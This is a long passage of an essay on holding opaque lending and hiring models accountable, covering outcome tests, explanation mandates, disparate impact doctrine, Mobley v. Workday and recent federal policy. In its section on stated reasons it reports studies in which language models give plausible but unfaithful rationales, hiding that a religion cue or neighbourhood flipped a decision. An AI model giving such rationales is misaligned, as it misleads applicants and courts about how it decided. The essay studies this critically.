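# Outcome testing and explanation mandates as ways to hold opaque models accountable

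## Effects and reasons as two grounds for judging a decision

Lenders, employers, landlords and public agencies use statistical models to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview, a flat or a benefit. Many of these models are opaque, meaning that the people who use, judge or are subject to them cannot tell how they get from input to decision. A court or regulator that wants to hold someone responsible for such a decision can look at the model's effects, meaning whom it accepts and refuses. It can also demand reasons and judge the decision by those.

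Both approaches are older than the models. The US Congress outlawed discrimination in employment in 1964 and in credit in 1974, when people made nearly all of these decisions. Software can now write a fluent reason for almost any decision, but that reason may have little to do with how the model made the decision.

Suppose a mortgage lender uses an opaque model to decide 1,500 applications. It approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A (60%) and 210 of 500 from group B (42%). The lender tells one of the 690 refused applicants, by letter, that her debt is too high for her income. Members of group B may want to challenge the gap in approval rates, and she may want to challenge her own refusal. Real American lenders refuse far fewer people, but their refusal rates also differ between groups. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites federal figures showing that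 in 2023 lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants for conventional home purchase loans and 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants.

### Why nobody can read the model

Models are opaque for different reasons, which have different remedies. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, follow Jenna Burrell in distinguishing opacity in the model itself from opacity caused by corporate secrecy or by a lack of technical skill.

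Secrecy is the easiest kind of opacity to cure, because a judge can order disclosure. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes a dispute in which an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which did not give the customer meaningful information about the logic behind it. The Court held that a firm that claims trade secrets are at stake must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the customer's.

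A disclosure order does not help someone who cannot understand what is disclosed. The Court accepted this when it held that merely sending a person the algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The remedy in such cases is an expert who can explain the material to them.

When a model is opaque because it is complex, experts cannot understand it either. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, describe modern models as millions of variables in a web of dependent behaviours, and the largest models now have far more variables. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, publishes research into their workings on its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where its own team writes that "nobody really knows how they work internally". So the developer of such a model cannot explain its workings to a lender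 that buys it.

Kim and Eisler call human cognition the original black box. They argue that American courts built disparate impact law (the law on neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group) to police decisions whose inner workings nobody could observe. A model is in one way easier to test than a loan officer, because an investigator can run it again on the same file with one detail changed, whereas the officer would remember the file from the first time.

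### Outcomes as evidence

An outcome test is any check that uses only a model's decisions. It has two forms, which people often confuse even though they are used to answer different questions.

Population statistics compare a model's results across groups. As Kim and Eisler describe the procedure, the investigator runs the model on a population, splits the results by race or sex, and tests whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. For the mortgage lender, this means comparing 60% with 42%. The investigator doesn't need to examine the model's internal workings. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, add that some discrimination is so subtle that it shows up only in aggregate, but that such statistics cannot establish blame or innocence for any one decision.

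In a counterfactual test, the investigator changes one input in a single application, runs the model again and sees whether the decision changes. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of resubmitting a loan application with only the applicant's race altered. Agarwal and colleagues ran a similar test on 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had refused. They gave four small open language models two versions of each application. One version kept the applicant's own neighbourhood, which had a majority or a high concentration of minority residents. The other changed only the two lines giving the neighbourhood's relative income and minority share, using figures from a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. For majority-Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of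 the altered ones.

That gap may be larger than a real lender's would be. The applications held no credit scores, so the models had little besides the neighbourhood to use in their place, and lenders are more likely to use larger models than these. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that language models can give different answers to identical prompts and that removing a comma can change the output. One changed decision may therefore be noise, so a serious test needs many pairs.

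American legislators have mostly focused on outcomes. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, surveys 75 federal and state bills on discrimination by AI and finds that more than 80% require developers or users to test, audit, report or adjust what systems produce.

### Stated reasons as evidence

An explanation mandate is a legal duty to give reasons for a decision to the person affected, a regulator or a court. The stated reasons, whether written by a person or a machine, are the rationale. Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose that a rationale should let an observer tell how far a particular input determined or influenced the result. The refused applicant's letter does this crudely by citing her debt-to-income ratio.

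The letter is evidence of how the model decided only if it is true, and she cannot tell whether it is true by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call a rationale plausible when people find it convincing, and faithful when it accurately reflects the reasoning that produced the model's decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) describe a loan case in which the model's rationales were plausible but not faithful. When they added one sentence about the applicant's religion to an application, the model's decision flipped. In both versions the model discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, but it treated the ratio as an insurmountable concern in one and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. It never cited religion, and either rationale, read alone, would look like ordinary underwriting.

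Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even careful readers cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful to how the model reasoned. If they understood the model well enough to judge that, they would not need the explanation. Their ratings therefore measure only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assumes the explanation shows how the model reasoned. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when there are legal consequences.

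Faithfulness is a matter of degree, though. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that language models' explanations of themselves help others, on average, predict what the models will do. But about 7% of the explanations from leading models led every predictor to the wrong answer.

A faithful explanation can still give a bad reason for a decision. If a model refused people because of their religion and its explanation stated this, the explanation would be faithful, and an applicant could use it to challenge the refusal. American credit rules require faithfulness, though they do not use the word. The official commentary, quoted in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023), requires that a creditor's reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

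### How the two kinds of evidence mix

Few laws rely on only one kind of evidence. A disparate impact case over hiring starts with statistics on outcomes. If they show a gap between groups, the employer must show that its practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the employer can lose if it refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would have met its needs. The case therefore moves from outcomes to reasons, but these are the employer's reasons for using the practice. An employer might be able to justify the practice without knowing why the model rejected a particular applicant.

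To win a negligence case, a claimant has to prove both an injury and that the defendant was careless. In a dispute over a model, the court would therefore examine how the defendant chose, tested and supervised it. Strict liability is much closer to a pure outcome test. As Doshi-Velez and colleagues explain, the defendant is liable because it caused the injury, and its explanation for its actions is irrelevant.

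Explanations can also borrow from outcome testing. Wachter and colleagues proposed that a lender could explain a refusal by telling the applicant what would have changed it. In their example, the bank refuses someone with an income of £30,000 and says it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. The bank can work this out without examining the model's internals. The Court of Justice has since held, in the Austrian case, that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data about them would have led to a different result. This kind of explanation is a claim about outcomes, so anyone with access to the model can check it by rerunning the model. "Your debt is too high for your income" is harder to check because it doesn't state how much lower the debt would have to be.

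### What a court would have to know about the lender

To judge the pattern, a court would need to know more than the two approval rates, including whether chance could explain the gap and whether applicants from the two groups had similar finances. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024), a study of American applications from 2018 and 2019, found that raw gaps in refusals shrank by roughly half after controls for factors such as credit score, debt relative to income, and borrowing relative to the home's value. If the same held for this lender, about 9 of the 18 percentage points would remain. The other 9 could still matter in the case, because the lender chose to score those factors and may have to defend that choice. The court would also ask what the lender needs the model to predict, how well the model predicts it, and whether another model would do about as well with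 a smaller gap.

It could answer all of this without learning why the model refused any particular person. But the applicants could not gather the evidence themselves. Kim and Eisler note that plaintiffs see only their own acceptance or refusal, and often do not know that an algorithm was involved.

The woman with the letter needs other facts. Her bank statements will show whether the lender had her debt and income right. To find out whether the ratio between them led to the refusal, an expert could start by running her application through the model again with less debt. If the model now approves her, the letter looks true. But if it also approves her with her original debt and a different neighbourhood, then either change would have got her the loan, and the letter mentioned only one of them. O'Shaughnessy notes that American credit rules forbid a creditor to leave out any factor that was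 a principal reason, so a letter with no false statements could still break the law.

The model refuses 58% of group B, but we cannot tell from that figure whether group membership played any part in her case. Equally, all 690 letters could be accurate and the lender could still have no adequate justification for the gap. An auditor who compares only refusal rates can also miss problems with the reasons. In the tests by Agarwal and colleagues, the French company Mistral's 7B model refused the two versions of each application at nearly the same rate. Yet when it refused both, it usually gave more reasons for the version with the minority neighbourhood. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for that version and 2.56 for the other.

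## How disparate impact law tests an opaque model

A disparate impact case over the mortgage lender's 18-point gap would begin with approval rates and could end with a court ordering the lender to use a different model. The sequence of proof comes from employment law under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Supreme Court extended the doctrine to housing by analogy in 2015, so lawyers use the same arithmetic and much of the same reasoning in disputes over home loans.

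### From *Griggs* to the statute

The doctrine dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Until 1965 Duke Power, an electricity company, openly kept Black workers at one of its North Carolina plants in the labour department, where the top jobs paid less than the lowest-paid jobs in the operating departments. The company dropped that rule when Title VII took effect, but new workers now needed a high school diploma and passing scores on two general aptitude tests to join any department except labour. In the 1960 census, 34% of White men in North Carolina had finished high school, against 12% of Black men.

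The lower courts found that the company had not adopted these requirements in order to discriminate. The Supreme Court ruled for the workers anyway, holding that Title VII also prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" (quoted in Kim and Eisler). The company had never properly studied whether its requirements had anything to do with the work, and White employees it had hired earlier without diplomas were still doing the work satisfactorily. The Court could decide the case without knowing why any particular worker had failed the tests.

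In 1991 Congress wrote the three steps of a disparate impact case into Title VII. The worker must prove that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the worker must prove that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. The law undid a 1989 decision, *Wards Cove v. Atonio*, under which an employer only had to produce some evidence of a justification, and the worker had to persuade the court that the justification was inadequate.

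A rationale for one person's rejection has almost no role in this sequence, because the employer has to justify the practice rather than the individual decision. In intentional discrimination cases, by contrast, the dispute usually centres on the employer's stated reason for rejecting the worker, which the worker tries to prove false. A model that writes plausible but unfaithful rationales can therefore do much more damage to a claim of intentional discrimination than to a disparate impact claim.

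### Measuring the disparity

The simplest measure of a disparity is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. For the mortgage lender it is 42% divided by 60%, or 0.70. By convention, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. This threshold, often called the four-fifths rule, comes from guidelines on employee selection that four federal agencies issued in 1978. The agencies meant it as a rule of thumb for their own enforcement, and it does not appear in Title VII or the fair lending statutes.

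The ratio ignores sample size, so courts also consider whether chance could have produced the gap. The usual calculation starts by supposing that both groups have the same chance of approval. The lender approved 810 of its 1,500 applicants, or 54%, so on that supposition it should have approved about 270 members of group B, and it approved 210. The calculation then divides the gap between the two rates by the typical gap that chance alone would produce:

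z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall rate. For the lender, z is 0.18 divided by 0.0273, or about 6.6. If only chance were at work, z would be above 2 or below −2 about one time in twenty. Courts have often treated two or three as the point at which chance stops being a good explanation, and the lender's 6.6 is far enough past it to effectively rule out chance.

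The ratio and the z score can point in opposite directions, as two more invented cases show.

| Case | Group A approved | Group B approved | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mortgage lender | 600 of 1,000 | 210 of 500 | 0.70 | 6.6 |
| A small landlord | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| A national lender | 6,000 of 10,000 | 5,700 of 10,000 | 0.95 | 4.3 |

The landlord has the worst ratio of the three, but chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The national lender's ratio is far above the warning line, but its gap is almost certainly not due to chance. If it had approved both groups at 60%, it would have approved 300 more people from group B. Under the 1978 guidelines, smaller differences can still count when they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not count when the numbers are small.

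The ratio also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. In 2023, lenders nationwide refused 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants, a nearly threefold difference. If every application not refused counts as an approval, the approval rates are 83.4% and 94.2%, and the impact ratio is 0.89. A lender with these rates would comfortably pass the four-fifths rule, which is a weak test when most applicants succeed.

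Neither number shows what caused the gap. The Supreme Court has insisted on proof of causation, which matters when a model is one stage in a process. Suppose a model scores job applicants and recruiters then choose whom to interview. A gap in the final hires could come from the model, the recruiters or both, so the plaintiff needs the results at the model's stage.

Title VII normally requires a worker to identify the particular practice at fault, but if the worker shows that the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. Under that provision, a worker can challenge an opaque model with hundreds of interacting inputs as a whole, without showing which input did the harm.

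### Whether opacity helps the plaintiff

Kim and Eisler go further and argue that disparate impact law suits algorithms better than it suits people. They give three reasons, which they call consistency, replicability and flatness.

Kim and Eisler call an algorithm consistent when it applies the same criteria, with the same weights, to everyone. A hiring manager may judge two identical résumés differently depending on the time of day or the order in which they arrive, which makes it hard to show that a pattern reflects one practice. Language models' answers also vary somewhat at random, but Kim and Eisler argue that a model draws them from a fixed distribution, so the pattern across a population stays stable. They cite Jiafu An and colleagues (2025), who had language models evaluate about 361,000 résumés and found consistent racial and gender disparities.

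Because the algorithm is replicable, an expert can rerun it to help identify the practice and to test alternatives. A data scientist can remove an input that correlates with race, retrain the model on more representative data, or try a simpler model, and then measure what would have happened, which nobody can do by redesigning how a manager thinks.

The most unusual of these claims is that algorithms are flat. Kim and Eisler describe a human decision as the product of explicit criteria, implicit bias, office culture and passing emotion, any of which could exclude people on its own. They argue that an algorithm has one set of inputs, one set of weights and no competing motives to disentangle. Even a neural network with billions of parameters can be flat in this sense.

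They conclude that opacity does not prevent a plaintiff from proving a disparity, which seems right and follows from *Griggs*. But the three properties belong to a fixed model, and the practice a plaintiff challenges usually includes more than that. Vendors update their models, customers change settings, and staff can override or ignore scores. If the mortgage lender changed versions every three months, its 1,500 decisions might come from four different models, and an expert could rerun them only if someone had kept each version. Even with a flat model, the plaintiff would still have to disentangle the overlapping motives of the people involved.

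### Whether good prediction proves business necessity

Kim and Eisler also think that opacity hurts the defendant at the justification stage. An employer has to explain why these inputs, with these weights, are necessary for the job, and they expect a company that cannot interpret its own model to struggle to do so. For this claim they cite scholarship about opacity rather than any case that an employer lost because of it.

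Earlier writers expected the reverse. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), argued that employers can often justify a practice by showing that it predicts job performance. Data mining is designed to find such predictors, so on their account a model may be lawful under Title VII even when the correlations it uses reflect past prejudice or flawed data. Pauline Kim (not the Kim of Kim and Eisler), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017), called the doctrine "a poor fit" for such systems. If a developer builds a model by searching for whatever correlates with a measure of job performance, saying that the model is related to job performance is close to a tautology.

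The disagreement is about what counts as a justification. Opacity is a serious handicap if an employer has to explain how a practice works. But an employer that only has to show that the practice predicts job performance can validate an opaque model as easily as a transparent one, by comparing scores with results. American law has long accepted this kind of comparison as evidence. The 1978 guidelines generally treat a selection procedure as related to job performance when the correlation between them is statistically significant at the 5% level. A very weak correlation can meet that standard if the sample is large. With records on 10,000 employees, a correlation of 0.05 gives a test statistic of about 5, which is highly significant, even though the scores account for only a quarter of 1% of the variation in performance.

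Even so, prediction has not always been enough. In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected an employer's validation study for several reasons that also apply to models. The employer had compared test scores with supervisors' rankings, and nobody could tell what standard the supervisors had used. It had also studied experienced White workers, mostly in senior jobs, but gave the tests to younger, less experienced applicants, many of whom were not White. So a court can ask what a model predicts, who measured it, and whether the people in the data resemble the applicants.

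The first of these questions matters a great deal. A model that accurately predicts whom a firm's managers would have hired has learned the managers' habits, but that accuracy is weak evidence that it can predict job performance. If the managers were biased, a more accurate model reproduces their bias more closely. The mortgage lender must likewise choose between predicting repayment and predicting its loan officers' past decisions.

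An employer may also have to justify where it sets the cutoff. In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), a federal appeals court reviewed a running test for transit police that most women failed. It held that the employer could not defend the cutoff merely by arguing that fitter officers are better officers. The employer had to show that the cutoff measured the minimum the job required, which it later did, and it won. Other courts have been more lenient, but under *Lanning* a model that ranks applicants well could still fail the legal test if the employer sets the passing score higher than the job requires.

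Good prediction is therefore strong evidence for the employer when the model predicts a sound measure of the work, and poor evidence otherwise. Barocas and Selbst seem closer to the law as it stands than Kim and Eisler, because an employer can produce a good validation study without understanding its model. Opacity hurts an employer most when the study is weak, because the employer then can't defend the model by explaining why its inputs make sense. The model's own rationales would be a poor substitute because, unlike a validation study, they support the employer's case only if they accurately describe how the model reached its decision. A screening tool might write that a candidate lacked project management experience, which sounds job-related, even if that played no part in its decision.

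### Model multiplicity and the search for alternatives

An employer or lender that justifies its model can still lose the case if the plaintiff shows that a less discriminatory alternative exists. This part of the law rarely helped plaintiffs challenge human decisions, for the reason Kim and Eisler give about managers' minds, but it may become the most important part in challenges to models.

The reason is model multiplicity, the existence of many models that perform about equally well on the same prediction task. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), by Emily Black, John Logan Koepke, Pauline Kim, Solon Barocas and Mingwei Hsu, argues that less discriminatory alternatives will therefore often be available. Kim and Barocas had both earlier doubted that the doctrine fitted algorithms, and multiplicity offers a way round a problem they had both described.

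Equally accurate models can have different effects because they make mistakes about different people. Suppose the lender could know which of its 1,500 applicants would repay, and that 590 members of group A and 250 members of group B would. Its current model makes 150 mistakes. It approves 60 people who would default (40 from group A and 20 from group B) and refuses 90 who would repay (30 from group A and 60 from group B). In total, it approves 600 people from group A and 210 from group B, as before.

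Suppose a second model also makes 150 mistakes and approves as many people who would default from each group as the first model does, but wrongly refuses 60 people from group A and 30 from group B. It approves 570 of 1,000 people in group A (57%) and 240 of 500 in group B (48%). Both models are 90% accurate and approve 810 people, but the impact ratio rises from 0.70 with the first model to 0.84 with the second. The remaining 9-point gap in this example comes almost entirely from a real difference in the share of each group that would repay.

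The lender would not know that the second model existed unless someone looked for it. Developers can search by training many versions with different inputs, settings or random starting points and comparing their accuracy and approval rates. The best version needs to be tested again on new applications, because when several hundred versions are compared on one set of data, part of the leader's advantage will be due to luck. The 1991 law also forbids employers from closing a gap by setting separate passing scores for each race.

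Title VII makes the worker prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, but the employer or its vendor has the data, the model and the engineers. Black and her co-authors would require companies to search for such alternatives themselves. Without that duty, a company that never looks can truthfully say that it knows of no alternative, and the plaintiff needs court-ordered access to prove that one exists. The parties may also dispute whether an alternative performs equally well. A lender might reject a model that is 89.5% accurate because the lost half a percentage point costs it money, and a court would then have to decide how much a smaller gap between groups is worth. The company's stated reasons matter here too, but the court can compare them with the measured results of both models.

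### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading disparate impact case against hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*, which a federal court in San Francisco has been hearing since 2023. Workday sells human resources software, reportedly to two-thirds of the Fortune 500 (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and every employer rejected him. His résumé lists Morehouse College, which his lawyers argue could have indicated his race. The Trump administration has said it will no longer pursue disparate impact claims, but private plaintiffs such as Mobley still can.

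Mobley sued the vendor instead of the employers, so he first had to show that the law covered the vendor. Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a history of the case, records that Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024, partly because it did not make a plausible case that Workday was an employment agency, an indirect employer or an agent. He tried again, and in July 2024 the judge dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, but let the disparate impact claims go ahead on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. She thought it plausible that the software was rejecting him automatically, given the number of rejections and the fact that some emails came outside business hours and one within an hour of his application.

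A plausible claim falls far short of proving a disparity. The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who said that applicants submitted more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, or roughly one offer for every 13 applications. If a million people with those average odds each applied for 100 jobs, nearly 400 of them would get no offer. Real applicants differ in their qualifications, so the true number would be higher. One would expect a record like Mobley's if the software discriminates, but some people would have such a record even if it did not. Telling these cases apart requires comparing rates for whole groups.

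#### The "unified policy" ruling

Mobley then asked to notify other applicants over 40 so they could join his age discrimination claim. Workday objected that employers choose whether to turn its AI features on, that the effects would vary between employers, and that applicants had different qualifications. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected these objections in its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*. Judge Lin held that Mobley had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy", the use of Workday's AI recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. The question of whether that system had a disparate impact on people over 40 had the same answer for everyone in the group.

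The judge limited the group to applicants whom the AI had processed but not recommended, and whose result either went to the employer or was an automatic rejection. Applicants could not join if the employer had chosen the criteria and Workday's software merely applied them, because the software would then be no different from a spreadsheet. Members did not have to show that they were qualified, because the injury they alleged was having to compete on unequal terms. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. The judge replied that the scale of an alleged wrong did not justify keeping its possible victims uninformed.

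Kim and Eisler contrast this ruling with *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), in which the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Wal-Mart as a class over pay and promotion. Wal-Mart had left those decisions to local managers, and the women could not identify a common way that thousands of managers had used their discretion. Kim and Eisler see Workday's algorithm as the identifiable practice that the women lacked. The *Dukes* opinion gives them some support. In a passage that Judge Lin quoted, the Court accepted that a biased testing procedure could unite everyone who had taken the test.

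The ruling establishes less than Kim and Eisler take from it, however, because the court accepted a unified policy as an allegation and has not yet found that one existed. Judge Lin applied a lenient standard, which she compared to asking whether a claim is plausible, and the only consequence was that other applicants would receive notice of the case. She said Workday could later present evidence that its system does not operate in a unified way. *Dukes*, by contrast, concerned a full class action, for which plaintiffs must prove that they have a question in common.

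#### The case since then

In July 2025 Judge Lin added applicants whom employers had screened with HiredScore, a set of AI features Workday had acquired. Workday argued that HiredScore was a separate product with different algorithms, and the judge again left that issue for later. Mobley's lawyers then added more plaintiffs, claims of sex discrimination, and claims under California law.

HR Dive reports that Workday also argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination statute does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, a position two federal appeals courts have adopted. Judge Lin's own court had decided the opposite in 2017, and she ruled that a later Supreme Court decision on deference to federal agencies had not undone that precedent. In July 2026, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused to let Workday take the question to the appeals court before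 the case ends. The age claim could therefore still fail on appeal, whatever the evidence shows.

The age claim also requires fewer steps of proof than a Title VII claim. Under Supreme Court decisions from 2005 and 2008, an employer can defend itself by proving that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and does not have to consider whether another practice would have excluded fewer older people. Model multiplicity therefore matters much less for the age claim, although the plaintiffs could still use it in their race and sex claims.

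On 22 June 2026 Judge Lin ruled on Workday's motion to dismiss parts of the latest complaint. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the claims under California law survived because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state. Workday can be directly liable under that law for its own part in the screening, even when the applicant and the job are outside California. A disability claim also survived. One plaintiff, Jill Hughes, alleges that the tools can detect indirect signs of illness, such as medical leave, and reject applicants because of them. The judge dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants and struck a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for screening its own staff, because the judge had not given permission to add either one.

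Workday responded to the ruling by saying that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Even if that rationale accurately describes the system as a whole, it does not answer a disparate impact claim. Duke Power's diploma requirement did not take race into account either. Hughes's claim illustrates the problem, because an employment history is a job qualification that may also reveal an illness. Workday also said that it tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. Results from those tests would be much more relevant to the claim than a description of the software's inputs.

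The plaintiffs asked to proceed as a class action on 14 September 2026. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's filings, which say that two companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them for itself. Workday also says that recruiters make the decisions, and that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them. If the court accepts this account, the "unified policy" would look more like the separate decisions of Wal-Mart's managers, and Kim and Eisler's idea of flatness would apply to each feature but not to the hiring process.

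Workday also offers its own outcome test. It says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. If the software were causing the rejections, the results should differ somewhat. But the declarations come from people who were suing, and most of their applications would probably have failed anywhere. The comparison also does not separate older applicants from younger ones. A stronger test would measure whether the gap in rejection rates between applicants over and under 40 widened after employers switched a feature on.

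The plaintiffs have not produced that evidence either. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained from the company do not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Judge Lin had suggested in 2025 that the parties could use graduation years in place of ages when identifying people to notify. The court is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued. It has not yet considered whether the software is job-related or whether a less discriminatory version exists.

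## The American dispute over liability for unintended effects

The race and sex claims against Workday depend on the rule that a company can be liable for a disparity nobody intended. Since 2025 the federal government has stopped bringing such claims, and its lawyers now argue that the Constitution forbids most of them. No court has yet struck down Title VII's disparate impact provisions on that ground, so the doctrine remains in use, mainly in private suits and under state law.

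### The constitutional objection and the reply

Critics object that disparate impact liability can push employers to make decisions based on race. In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam, and White candidates did better as a group than Black candidates. The city discarded the results and promoted nobody because it feared a disparate impact suit. A group of White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court held that the city had itself discriminated intentionally, because it had no strong basis for thinking it would have lost a disparate impact case. Justice Antonin Scalia added that disparate impact law places "a racial thumb on the scales", and predicted that the Court would eventually have to decide whether the Constitution allows it.

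The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, took up Scalia's argument in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It reasons that almost every hiring requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so employers who are liable for disparities have a constant incentive to adjust their results by race. The government may not discriminate by race, and the office argues that it may not pressure private employers to do so either. The office would therefore keep disparate impact only as a way to detect hidden intent. An employer would be liable when a practice has unequal effects and so little business justification that someone probably intended them.

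Defenders of the doctrine reply that it has never required equal results. An employer that can justify its practice may keep it despite the gap, unless the employer refuses an alternative that would serve it as well. Title VII also expressly does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance. Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson answered the opinion in November 2026, in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that the government's lawyers misdescribed the standard of proof and offered no evidence that it forces employers to discriminate. In their view, the doctrine removes arbitrary barriers to work, and Congress wrote it into the statute. The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026) gives examples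 of such barriers, including unnecessary degree requirements, credit checks, limits on commuting distance and AI résumé reviews.

New Haven's experience shows that employers do face this pressure. But the city lost in *Ricci*, so an employer that responds to a gap by discarding results because of race already breaks the law. *Ricci* is only one case and can't show how often employers do this.

### The federal retreat

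In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which objects that disparate impact liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. According to *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026), the order told agencies to stop using this liability as far as they could, reconsider pending cases and settlements that relied on it, and explore whether federal law overrides state versions. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to drop disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department also removed it from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

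The dispute next reached credit, where the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. Since 1977 regulators had read the Act to include an "effects test", the credit-law term for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. Its main reason, quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, was that the Act has no "effects-based language". The bureau also raised the constitutional objection.

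The textual argument is the stronger of the two. The credit statute forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. Title VII also covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" workers because of those characteristics, and the Fair Housing Act covers practices that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The Supreme Court relied on such phrases when it approved disparate impact claims in housing in 2015.

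The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), issued on 12 June, agrees with the CFPB that the Act covers only intentional discrimination. The office acknowledges that in 2018 it informally told the bureau that the opposite reading was reasonable. It explains that courts then deferred to any reasonable reading by an agency. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so the office now looks for the single best reading. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which had asked for the opinion, also gave up disparate-impact claims in August.

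### *Louisiana v. Callais*

The opinion on Title VII, dated 9 June 2026, relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a voting rights case that the Supreme Court decided in April. Congress had amended the Voting Rights Act in 1982 so that voters could win by showing discriminatory results, without proving intent. Louisiana drew a second congressional district with a Black majority after lower courts found that a map with only one probably violated the Act by diluting Black votes. Non-Black voters challenged the new map and won. The Court held that the Act imposes liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that the majority had turned an effects test into a purpose test.

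*Callais* does not change Title VII or the Fair Housing Act, but Banks and colleagues fear that courts will apply its reasoning to other disparate impact laws. The Voting Rights Act contained perhaps the clearest instruction Congress has ever given to consider racial effects, and if that was not enough, they see little reason to expect the other laws to hold up. *The Volokh Conspiracy*, a legal blog that welcomed the opinion, read it as inviting the Court to "update" *Griggs* in the same way (The Volokh Conspiracy (2026)).

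Unlike a state that draws a majority-Black district, an employer that drops a pointless diploma requirement does not sort people by race. This important difference gives defenders of Title VII a good argument, but the argument is weaker when an employer chooses between models by comparing their results for each race.

### The three proposed limits

The Office of Legal Counsel proposed three limits on Title VII claims, and each would make it harder to challenge an opaque model.

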